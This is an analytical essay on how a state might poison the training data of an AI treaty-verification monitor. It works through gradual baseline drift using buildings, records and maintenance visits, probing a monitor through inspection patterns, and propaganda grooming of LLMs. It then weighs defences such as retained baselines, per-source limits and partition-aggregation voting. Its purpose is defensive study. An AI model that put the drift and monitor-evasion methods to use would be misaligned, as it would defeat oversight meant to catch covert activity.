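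Something similar might happen to a government that overdid its campaign. A dozen over-equipped warehouses might pass as variations on a normal warehouse, while 300 could form a separate category that analysts would want to understand. The experiment didn't test a slow campaign, though. Its attacker added all the poisoned files in one retraining round, whereas a state could spread its buildings over ten. Human checkers also gave every file its true label, but the state's warehouses would already be labeled correctly.

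### Buildings last and traffic doesn't

To apply any of this to a territory, someone has to supply the steered points. Each point is a building, a power load or a record, and these three kinds behave quite differently over time.

For the look of a country's buildings, the formula for full memory is the better guide, and in the example it gives 13 years instead of four. A warehouse built in 1995 is in this year's satellite images and will be in next year's. So even if the operators train only on the latest twelve months, the images show almost everything that was standing before the campaign began. A web request, by contrast, reaches the server once and soon drops out of the retraining window.

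Thirteen years is still optimistic, because the state would have to add 6,390 unusual buildings to a country that started with 1,000, which is not realistic. A shift of 0.2 radii would take 220 buildings, which is conceivable for a large economy over a decade if other construction is slow.

A narrow baseline would be easier to shift. In the million-tile example, only 200 of the country's buildings were large and drew a lot of power. If the monitor kept a separate baseline for those, about 44 steered buildings would shift it by 0.2 radii. The more closely operators tailor the baseline to buildings that resemble data centres, the better the monitor can pick out an odd one, but the fewer buildings the state needs to shift the baseline.

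Taking photographs more often doesn't change the state's share of the training data. Weekly images turn one warehouse into 52 data points a year, but they do the same for every other warehouse. The state also doesn't need to know when the monitor will be retrained. Kravchik and colleagues note that an attacker who doesn't know the schedule has to inject false data repeatedly, but a building is there whenever the operators collect their images.

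Refitting old buildings would move the average faster than adding new ones, because each refit removes a data point near the original centre as well as adding one at the edge. For example, a government could subsidise refrigeration in existing warehouses instead of building new cold stores. The subsidy would also give it an ordinary economic explanation for the change.

Power loads and records are transient, so retraining on a short window of recent data drops the old ones. If a monitor learns normal warehouse power use from the last two years of utility data, a state that raises the reported figures by a few per cent a year will have replaced the whole baseline within two years. Records are also the easiest data to produce, at least where nobody abroad can check them.

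Activity falls somewhere in between, and it matters most for monitors that watch known sites. For example, Morić and Korda would look for an abnormal rate of maintenance at missile bases, but a patient state could raise the usual rate beforehand.

Suppose that maintenance crews visit a base four times a month, and the monitor accepts anything within two visits of the average over the past 24 months. The state wants to make ten visits in one month without raising an alarm. Ten is 3 radii from the centre, so the fixed-window formula gives 48 months. The state would schedule six visits in the first month, raise the number gradually, and reach ten after four years. On average it would make four extra visits a month, or 192 in total. These extra visits would cost far less than 35 refrigerated warehouses.

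This case also lacks the two obstacles that make the method so hard to use with buildings. The state controls every visit to its own base, so nobody else's behaviour pulls the average back. It also no longer makes only four visits a month, so there are no ordinary months for the monitor to flag by mistake. The method resembles repeated military exercises that accustom foreign observers to troop movements. It would fail against anyone who compared current visits with the first year's figures, because visits would have risen from four a month to ten.

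### Growth that nobody planned

A state might not need to shift the monitor's baseline deliberately, because the growth of lawful AI sites could shift it anyway. In March 2025, the largest sites had a capacity of about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. At that pace, the capacity of the largest site doubles roughly every 11 months. A covert site of 150 megawatts would have been about half the size of the largest lawful site in March 2025, but less than a sixth of it by September 2026.

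A monitor with a baseline from early 2025 would flag many lawful sites today. One retrained on recent images would not flag them, but it would also be less likely to flag a large new substation beside an industrial estate. The operators can't use the old baseline just because it is stricter, since most of the extra alarms would be false.

Growth at declared AI sites, however, does little to hide a cluster disguised as something else. A hall that passes for a cold store looks more normal when real cold stores get bigger, and one that passes for a factory does when factories switch from gas to electricity. A government could study which kinds of building were changing fastest and imitate one of those. It would pay for one disguised hall, while private firms unknowingly supplied the steered points. Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of $v/(1-v)$ would then no longer apply, because it assumes that everyone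 else's data don't shift.

Deliberate drift should leave some traces that natural drift doesn't. In the most efficient campaign, the data points for new buildings all fall on one line, just inside the boundary of what the monitor treats as normal. In a changing economy, new buildings differ from the old ones in many ways, and some regularly cross the boundary. A run of new warehouses that all came close to triggering an alarm but never did would therefore be suspicious. A careful state could vary its buildings more naturally, but it would then need more of them.

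Bhargava tried to use such traces as a defence by watching for the drift that poisoned points cause. This could reveal that an attack was under way, but it made the anomaly detector worse at its ordinary job. For a treaty monitor, that would mean more missed clusters, more false alarms or both. A country in an industrial boom would probably suffer most, because its lawful buildings would also be changing quickly.

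An AI agreement could reduce natural drift. If it capped the size of lawful clusters, declared sites would stop growing, and a new 300-megawatt connection would stand out more each year. But the cap wouldn't apply to cold stores, battery plants or aluminium smelters, so a state could still hide a cluster among them.

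## Has any state shaped what observers or AI models took to be normal?

Nobody has publicly reported a case of a state poisoning the training data of a treaty-monitoring model, and few such models exist. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a survey for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) calls data poisoning a practical method that is no longer hypothetical. But none of the survey's four main cases involves a treaty. In one, users redirected the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016. Two others are research demonstrations, namely the work by Carlini and colleagues on Wikipedia and LAION and a 2018 study of models that calculate doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Only the fourth, a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network, is a campaign with links to a state.

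A successful campaign would leave few traces, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The useful precedents come from other fields, and several did not involve any attempt to deceive a monitor.

### Egypt in 1973 and India in 1998

In the missile-base example, a state slowly increased its maintenance visits until ten a month looked normal. Egypt did something similar with troops. For several years after the 1967 war, its army held exercises near the Suez Canal, across from Israeli forces. In the spring of 1973, Israel raised its alert at considerable expense, but no attack came. When Egyptian troops gathered again that autumn, Egypt said it was another exercise. On 6 October, they crossed the canal and attacked.

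CIA analysts wrote in a bulletin a few hours earlier that the Egyptian exercise might be larger and more realistic than previous ones but did not look like preparation for an offensive, according to WMRA (2013), an American public radio station that quotes the bulletin. The CIA's Middle East expert also thought Egypt was exercising as it had before, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. The analysts noticed that this exercise was unusual but explained the difference away. An anomaly detector with a fixed threshold might have raised an alarm, but the same people would have decided how to respond.

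Egyptian commanders later described the exercises as deliberate cover, and the attack did come as a surprise, but it is less clear how much the exercises contributed. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* explains that analysts thought Arab military weakness would prevent an attack, and did not consider that leaders might start a war for political ends even though they expected to lose it. Rezk's *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* argues that British and American intelligence understood President Sadat's intentions well and were wrong mainly about what his army could do. Either mistake could have produced the same bulletin without any exercises.

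The exercises did not fool everyone. An official review that December found that the evidence had been "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" (Penney 2012, *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). The National Security Agency was confident that the foreign communications it had intercepted pointed to an imminent Egyptian attack, but the CIA did not accept this reading (Keeley 2023). A treaty body could face the same problem if its satellite monitor classified a site as normal but evidence from a less familiar source suggested otherwise.

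By contrast, India kept its test site looking unchanged as it prepared for its nuclear tests of May 1998. In December 1995, American satellites had photographed preparations at the site, Pokhran, in the Indian desert. The United States confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and no test followed. When India prepared again in 1998, its engineers worked mostly at night and returned heavy machinery to its usual place before morning. The CIA gave no warning of the five nuclear explosions that India announced on 11 and 13 May. A review led by Admiral David Jeremiah partly blamed an assumption in Washington that India's new government would behave as Americans would have in its place.

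The deception was deliberate, but it lasted months at most and did not change what observers took to be normal, so it was concealment rather than poisoning. What happened in 1995 is more relevant, because when the United States showed India what the satellites had seen, it also showed India what to hide. A treaty body might do the same whenever it asked to inspect a particular building.

### Mining blasts and medical isotopes

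Nuclear test monitoring has to pick out rare violations from frequent industrial activity, much as an AI treaty monitor would. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered whether a state could set off a small nuclear device during a large mining blast, so that seismologists would attribute the tremor to the mine. Mines usually fire their charges in rows, fractions of a second apart, which produces a different signal from a single explosion. A country that made very large single blasts routine would make this difference less useful for identifying a nuclear test. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 asks states to volunteer information about single chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more.

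Nobody has publicly identified a nuclear test hidden in this way, so the case shows only that people worried about this deception. Such worries can still affect a treaty. Daley describes the argument over a related trick, in which a state muffles a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The muffling was real, but how much a cheat could gain from it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and containment. Opponents of a test ban stressed the assumptions that most favoured the cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason to reject the ban, while supporters stressed how hard the trick would be to carry out. Opponents of an AI treaty could use the possibility of poisoned training data in the same way.

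A handful of factories have unintentionally raised the background level of radioactive xenon over much of the world. They irradiate uranium to make molybdenum-99, the source of an isotope used in millions of hospital scans, and release the same kinds of xenon that underground nuclear tests can leak. The test-ban network has stations that measure this xenon in the air. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon that might have come from the test, and scientists had to work out how much came instead from the isotope plant at Chalk River, Ontario.

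The xenon releases went on for decades and have only partly ended. Chalk River stopped routine production in 2016, and several other producers have agreed to aim for lower emissions or to share measurements from their chimneys. Monitoring remained useful despite the releases, because scientists can compare the proportions of different xenon isotopes and use weather models to trace the gas to its source. The closest parallel in an AI treaty would be a boom in cold stores that nobody had planned as cover.

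### Closed databases

A state can also act more directly, by withholding records. In spring 2023, news organisations reported that several Chinese data services had begun to limit foreign users' access. CNKI, China's largest academic database, told foreign universities that it would suspend access to some collections, including theses and statistical yearbooks, from 1 April. Wind, a financial-data company, stopped supplying some business information to overseas subscribers, and researchers abroad had trouble opening commercial copies of the company register. Data security was one reason given under Chinese law. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were also alarmed by American think tanks using such sources to study Chinese technology.

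The restrictions were deliberate, but they do not show that China wanted to bias an AI model. They were also incomplete, since Bloomberg's journalists could still use Chinese documents to trace the data centre projects approved in Xinjiang and Qinghai in late 2024. In March 2024 China relaxed its general rules on sending data abroad, but this did not require any database to readmit foreign readers.

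Missing records can bias a monitor even if none of the remaining records are false. If a government closes its company register but leaves official news sites open, a language model trained on what remains learns about the country mainly from the government's account. State media is usually free to read and available in many languages, so much of it ends up in training data.

### State media in training data

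In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained simple language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, on Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Words such as "democracy" had more negative associations in the model trained on Baidu Baike, and the difference carried over to a program that sorted news headlines into positive and negative. The censors had been controlling what people could read, and the effect on language models was probably incidental.

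Both researchers later worked on *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), part of a larger project on current models. The team first searched for Chinese state-coordinated writing in CulturaX, an open collection of web text that developers use for training. They compared sequences of five words and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. That was about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. As in the million-tile example, the state supplied a small part of the whole but a large part of the data on the subject it cared about.

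The team then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive state-media phrases. The models completed between 3 and 10% of them correctly, a rate at least as high as for ordinary web text. This suggests that the phrases were in their training data.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued the training of Meta's Llama-2-13b on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect, according to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). The bias also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems. But the researchers added these articles in a block at the end of the model's training.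 The same 6,400 documents scattered through CulturaX would probably have had much less influence.

The remaining studies tested models already in public use. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese-language answer as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of one language, models gave more pro-government answers in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues point out that this last result is only a correlation. Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, and private writers there may also be more favourable to the government, or more careful.

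Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, reports that the researchers suspect the bias is a by-product of how companies train their models, not an effort to manipulate them. They also warn that states might exploit the same route on purpose. China has controlled its media for decades, so the effect isn't limited to a campaign with an end date. But a kinder opinion of a government is easier to teach a model than a factual error about one type of building, and none of the six studies tested how well a model spots a suspicious permit.

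Filtering out official websites would remove only some of this material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state outlets' own websites made up only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb, another large training collection. Waight and colleagues counted matching wording wherever it appeared and got a figure about eight times higher. The two collections differ, so the comparison is rough, but copying probably accounts for some of the gap. Brandon Stewart, one of Waight's co-authors, describes how the same phrases move through newspapers, apps and reposts until they look like ordinary background. A false entry in a land registry could spread in a similar way through business directories and local news.

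The state's share can be much larger in less common languages. The last column below multiplies the two shares that Li and colleagues report.

| Language | Pages from state or public media | Part of these from government-controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
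| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is not always one state's share, because the outlets may belong to several governments, including foreign ones. Even so, a monitor that reads local documents would rely on the language in which the inspected state and its allies have the most influence.

English-language data show how the mix can shift when other people withdraw. Between 2013 and 2025, government-controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93% of the state and public media pages in FineWeb's English text. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when independent broadcasters began to block the programs that collect web pages. State and public media together fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages over the same period. Controlled outlets therefore went only from about 0.14% to 0.18% of the total, while most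 of the independent pages disappeared. (Li and colleagues applied 2025 judgements of who controls each outlet to every year. With the 2022 judgements, the rise is from 33% to 82%.)

A government can also create this kind of gap by law. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered its Russian-language data partly because Russia suppresses writing that contradicts the official view on certain topics. What remains online disproportionately agrees with the state, even when the state did not write it.

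### The Pravda network

The Pravda network appears to be a deliberate attempt to do what state media may have done by accident. Its websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted 150 of these sites, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that the network publishes more than 3.6 million articles a year, most of which no human has read. The German site alone has published over 800,000 articles since June 2023.

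Researchers infer from this that the network writes for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named this practice "LLM grooming", but wrote only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. There is more direct evidence about another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Its leaked plans proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which draws on a Bloomberg report. The plans are evidence of what the agency wanted to do, but do not establish that any platform learned from such pages.

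A chatbot may repeat the network's claims because it learned them in training, or because it searched the web to answer a user's question and read the network's pages. The second route, called retrieval, doesn't change the model itself, and the operator can prevent it by blocking the sites. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training in its headline, but the passage it quotes from NewsGuard is about "retrieved data".

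NewsGuard had reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, found a much lower rate. In April 2025, the audit tested four chatbots with 13 questions, asking each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Separately, 8% cited a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim as unverified or disputed.

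All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, and almost all of those answers came from Microsoft's Copilot. The authors blamed data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover, so that a search turns up whatever else exists. They thought foreign manipulation was probably not the main cause. The two explanations overlap, though, because someone who wanted to groom a chatbot would sensibly choose topics that nobody else wrote about. The audit was also small, and it counted citations, which show what a chatbot looked up but very little about its training.

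A test from October 2026 suggests that newer models still have trouble with such topics. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately used questions about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets ignored. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated the claim in about 70% of them, though they often named a Russian source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers, and Mistral did so in about 34%. When researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a particular Ukrainian village, its answers ranged from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

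The rates are high because of the questions chosen, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. But questions about a covert cluster would be more like GDI's than like ordinary ones. If the hall is in a closed industrial zone and the local press doesn't cover it, the government's permit may be the only document a search can find.

It is harder to establish whether the Pravda network has also entered training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab looked for the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that is a source for many training datasets. Its report *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) counts 37 pages from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The archive adds roughly 2 billion pages a month, and developers filter what they take from it, so a page in the archive may never reach a model.

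DFRLab tried to test this last step by giving a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a known article and checking whether it could supply the rest. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year. It could not do the same for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so this failure does not prove that the site was missing from Llama's. The test could not settle the question for the Pravda network, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

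DFRLab nonetheless expects that the 40,000 pages will almost certainly skew future models, a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a model. But when Pravda makes claims about well-covered events, the training data also contains a great deal of other text about those events, which is not true of a backdoor's trigger.

Web archives can also miss a state's pages by accident. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names, built websites that load their articles with a script. Common Crawl does not run these scripts, so it archived empty pages. A government that published its permits on a similar site would unintentionally keep them out of the archive. Anyone running a poisoning campaign would have to check that Common Crawl could read their pages.

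Retrieval is easier to study because experimenters can choose what a model reads. Li and colleagues asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to, and let them consult state media before answering. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the models had read, most strongly when the articles were in English and written for foreigners. When the models read state media from all the rival countries together, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less often with Wikipedia. At least two governments publish their side of a border dispute, but there may be no second government publishing about a warehouse in the interior of one country.

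## What could defeat a campaign that lasts for years?

A government may be the only source of documents about a warehouse in its interior, but one false permit would not change what a monitor classifies as normal. The state would have to keep shaping records and buildings through many rounds of retraining. Over that time it would face difficulties unrelated to the monitor's defences.

### Steering without seeing the scores

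The attackers in Kravchik and Shabtai's industrial experiments knew everything about the detector, so they could calculate which false reading to send next. A government would not know what score the monitor gave its latest warehouse. It would see, at most, which sites the inspectors asked to visit.

Visits are a poor substitute for scores. Suppose the monitor flags about 100 sites and inspectors visit 18 of them a year, chosen at random. A flagged building then has an 82% chance of getting no visit that year. If the state builds one test warehouse and thinks the monitor equally likely to flag it or not, a year without a visit lowers its estimate of that chance from 50% to only

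$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.82}{0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5} \approx 45\%.$$

Twenty test warehouses would give the state a clearer answer. If all 20 were among the 100 flagged sites, the chance that inspectors visited none of them in a year would be about 1%. But the state would have paid for 20 buildings before finding out whether the design worked. The operators could also make the result harder to interpret by visiting some unflagged sites at random, though each would use up one of the 18 visits.

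### Models and chips change faster than buildings

The state also can't know what kind of model will analyze images of its buildings in ten years. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, planted backdoors in three image classifier designs, using four kinds of trigger and two collections of photographs. Several combinations of design and trigger worked more than 60% of the time. But on photographs of flowers, one design resisted the attack far better than the other two.

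The misleading buildings stay in the images when the model is replaced, so every new model will learn from them too. But replacing the model makes the campaign's result harder to predict, which is a serious drawback for a government about to risk a covert cluster on that result.

Chips change quickly too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart) cites an estimate that chips' computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued, computing that takes 100 megawatts today would take about 15 megawatts in four years and less than 1 megawatt in ten. A state that had spent a decade making 100-megawatt warehouses look ordinary might then no longer need one. It would still need a large site to keep up with rivals who were also buying better chips, but that site might have different cooling equipment from what it had planned to disguise.

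### Archives and leaks

Foreign archives already hold images from before any such campaign. The Functional Map of the World, a dataset used to test land-use models, includes pictures from as early as 2002. A government can't change copies of images or documents that other people hold. When Chinese data services restricted foreign access in 2023, they could not take back what foreign libraries had already downloaded.

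The campaign would also have to stay secret. Suppose that each person who knows its purpose has a 0.1% chance per year of revealing it to a foreign government or journalist. If 500 people know, the chance that none of them does so in ten years is

$$0.999^{\,500 \times 10} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With only 20 people, it is about 82%. These figures are invented and assume that people act independently, but they show why a state would tell as few officials as possible. It could tell very few, because the civil servants who run a refrigeration subsidy don't need to know why it exists. But somebody has to choose the buildings with the monitor in mind, and written plans can leak, as those of Russia's Social Design Agency did.

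Researchers disagree about how much insiders would help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more doubtful when the stakes are high, because a state can keep witnesses away from inspectors or employ only people it trusts.

### What else could the state do with the money?

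In the earlier example, a small shift in the baseline required 220 buildings, or about 44 for a narrow baseline. If the extra equipment cost $20 million per building, which is only a guess, the campaign would cost $4.4 billion, or $880 million for the narrow baseline. The chips for a 100,000-chip cluster would cost $7 billion at the $70,000 per chip that Unemployment Labs used. A state that could afford the cluster could probably afford the campaign, especially since a working cold store earns rent.

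The state might get more for its money by dividing the cluster among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They suppose, for illustration, that splitting 100,000 chips among 20 such sites would make a training run 30% more expensive, and they think a determined state would pay that. Thirty percent of the price of the chips would be $2.1 billion.

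More sites also mean more chances of discovery. If the verifier has a 5% chance of finding each of 20 sites, and the chances are independent, it will find at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

A single large site with a 30% chance of discovery would be safer than several small sites unless the chance of finding each small site is below about 1.8%. That seems possible for 6-megawatt buildings, which a monitor designed to find huge halls might not examine.

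The cost comparison depends on guesses, but dispersal and ordinary concealment also have the advantage of not needing years of preparation. A state would therefore probably hide its cluster by those means first and add deliberate drift where it takes little effort, such as in its own records or in the number of maintenance visits to its own bases.

### Bias that nobody planned

These obstacles would hinder a deliberate campaign, but a monitor's training data can become biased without one. A secrecy law or a boom in cold stores can bias the data even though neither is aimed at a model. Lawmakers don't need feedback from the monitor, the cold stores earn back their cost, and nobody has to hide why the law was passed or the stores were built.

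The state can't choose which way such changes will move the data. If its warehouses became more efficient, for example, a hall with a large grid connection would stand out more. But the monitor's builders can't catch unplanned bias by looking for deliberate manipulation, so they need measures that work whatever the cause.

### Keeping the old pictures

The builders could keep a baseline model from before the agreement and run it alongside the current one. If the old model flags a building and the new one doesn't, retraining has changed the verdict, and someone can ask why. Keeping the old images is better than keeping the old model, because the operators can then train each new model design on them. Images from 2013 also can't contain a cluster of today's AI chips, which an anomaly detector might learn as normal.

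The old baseline's drawback is false alarms. Suppose that each year another 1% of a country's 10,000 large buildings acquire lawful equipment that the baseline doesn't recognise. After ten years, it would flag 1,000 lawful buildings, and inspecting them all at 18 a year would take more than 55 years. The disagreements would include a real cluster, but the operators couldn't tell which one it was.

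The old data are more useful for comparing totals. They would show, for example, that heavily cooled warehouses had become five times as common in one province. The operators could then ask the state for an explanation and check it against trade data. If the country's industry really was growing, the explanation would often be true.

### Limiting each source

A second measure limits any one data supplier's influence on the model. Training adjusts the model's numbers in small steps, and each step is normally based on an average over all the examples, so a supplier with more examples has more influence. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends keeping each source's data separate. The operators would calculate a step from each source's data, then combine those steps using a rule that limits the effect of any single source, such as taking the middle value.

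Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, a cap on the state's share of new data would also put an upper limit on deliberate drift. But it is hard to decide what counts as one source. Every image in a national baseline shows the state's own territory, so a limit per country wouldn't help. The operators could limit each builder instead, but a government can act through many builders. Documents have the same problem because state-media wording also appears on websites that the state doesn't own.

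A limit can also remove information that the monitor needs. *OmniMed-FL* (2026), a study of medical models trained on data from several sources, warns that rules for reducing the influence of unusual data may discard genuine evidence about rare cases. The study did not include an attacker, so it could not measure how much protection such a rule would provide. In a treaty monitor, the rule might discard data on the United Arab Emirates' indoor substations because no other country's data included them.

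### Two hundred votes to fifty

The limits so far reduce an attacker's influence but don't guarantee anything. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a way to prove that a particular verdict would stay the same despite a given amount of poisoned data. The method divides the training data into separate slices and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a slice using only that example's content (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so an attacker who adds one example can't move the others to different slices. The models then vote on each new image.

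Suppose there are 250 models, and they vote 200 to 50 that a building is a data centre. An added example enters only one slice, so at worst it changes one vote. After 74 such changes the vote is 126 to 124, and the verdict stands. One more makes it 125 to 125. Levine and Feizi give ties to the category with the lower number, which is "warehouse" in the numbering used earlier, so the verdict is safe against

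$$\left\lfloor \frac{200 - 50 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 74$$

added examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. The same limit applies to examples that the attacker removes. An altered example counts twice, because its old version disappears from one slice and its new version may land in another. The verdict is therefore guaranteed against only 37 altered examples.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. An ordinary disguise would fool such a model, so voting offers no guarantee against it.

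Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who change only labels. All the models learn general features from the whole set of unlabelled images, but each model gets only one slice of the labels. A false label therefore affects only one model, so a vote of 200 to 50 is safe against 74 false labels. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs. The last column gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand.

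| What the attacker may change | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any example, by adding or removing it | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Any example, by adding or removing it | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

In the general version, 250 models did worse than 50 on both measures. Each of the 250 learned from only about 200 photographs and was right 35% of the time on its own, so the votes were rarely lopsided. The version for labels did much better, and it suits a monitor whose satellite images are authentic but whose labels come from the state. It doesn't help against misleading buildings, because they change the images too.

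*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of models this requires. Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one false label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many false labels each model could withstand. On CIFAR-10, ten models assessed this way could be guaranteed against up to 26.5% more false labels, for a typical test image, than 1,000 models under the old assumption. Their main results are for idealised, infinitely wide networks, and the method covers only false labels.

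### When one state supplies thousands of examples

In the earlier example of a million image tiles, the inspected state had 200 tiles of large buildings with high electricity use. If the operators spread these at random over 250 slices, about 138 slices would receive at least one. That is more than 74, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

The verdict wouldn't necessarily change, because each slice would also hold about 20 correctly labelled data centres from abroad. But if every model that had seen a local example followed its label, the models would classify the covert cluster as a warehouse by 138 votes to 112. Guaranteeing the verdict against 200 false labels would take at least 401 models, all voting the same way. If the state corrupted all 20,000 of its tiles, the guarantee would take more than 40,000 models, each learning from the labels of about 25 tiles.

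Random slicing also leaves roughly the same mix of examples in each slice. If over-equipped warehouses outnumber similar-looking data centres in the country by nine to one, the average slice will have about the same ratio. Models trained on these slices would tend to make the same mistake, so a vote among them would produce it too.

Slicing is more promising against attacks that need a fixed number of poisoned examples, like the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents. If the data were split among 250 models and it took 250 documents to poison each one, an attacker would need 31,500 documents to poison a majority of 126 models, and more if the attacker couldn't choose which slice each document ended up in.

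*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives some support to this. It tested an attack on language models that manipulated 10% of the preference data, which teach a model what kind of answer people prefer. With one target, the attack succeeded 35.7% of the time against a single model but only 1.49% of the time against a vote of 20 models, each trained on a slice of the data. If the slices were random, about a tenth of each was still manipulated, so the attack may have succeeded less often because each model was trained on fewer manipulated examples. However, a government would design its attack to defeat the vote, which this attack wasn't designed to do.

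A much stronger guarantee of this general kind may not exist. If the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn efficiently from few examples. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and the constant factor can be large in practice.

### One slice for each country

The operators could put all of a state's data into one slice of the training data. *CARVY-FL* (2026) examines a similar system for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Each organisation belongs to one group, each group trains its own model, and the models vote. A dishonest organisation can affect only one vote, however much data it supplies.

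Suppose that 25 countries each have a slice, and the models vote 20 to 5 that a building is a data centre. By the same formula as before, the verdict is safe even if seven countries corrupt everything they supplied:

$$\left\lfloor \frac{20 - 5 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor = 7.$$

The inspected state would have one vote whether it falsified 20,000 labels or two million. To influence more votes, it would need help from other countries or a way to get its examples filed under their names.

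The drawback is that 24 of the 25 models were trained without data from the country being judged, and models tend to be less accurate on countries missing from their training data. If a design existed in only one country, only one model would have been trained on it, and the others would outvote that model. The guarantee is only that poisoning can't change the verdict, which could be wrong even without poisoning.

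Operators might lose less accuracy if they gave every model the same trusted images and divided only the doubtful ones by source. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the voting method to data whose items depend on one another, as neighbouring buildings do because they share a grid and a planning office. It also separates items known to be clean from those an attacker may have changed. Operators would first have to decide which images to trust, and the government can influence what even an authentic photograph of its territory shows.

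### With and without the state's data

Training two models may be enough to defeat such a campaign, if people examine the cases where their results differ. The operators would train one model on all the data and the other on everything except data from the inspected state. If the first model clears a building that the second flags, the inspected state's data caused the difference.

Suppose the model trained without local data flags 500 of 10,000 buildings, the model trained with local data flags 100, and 420 buildings are flagged only by the first. An analyst who spent 20 minutes on each of those 420 could look at them all in 140 hours, less than a month's work. False labels would be the easiest problem to find.

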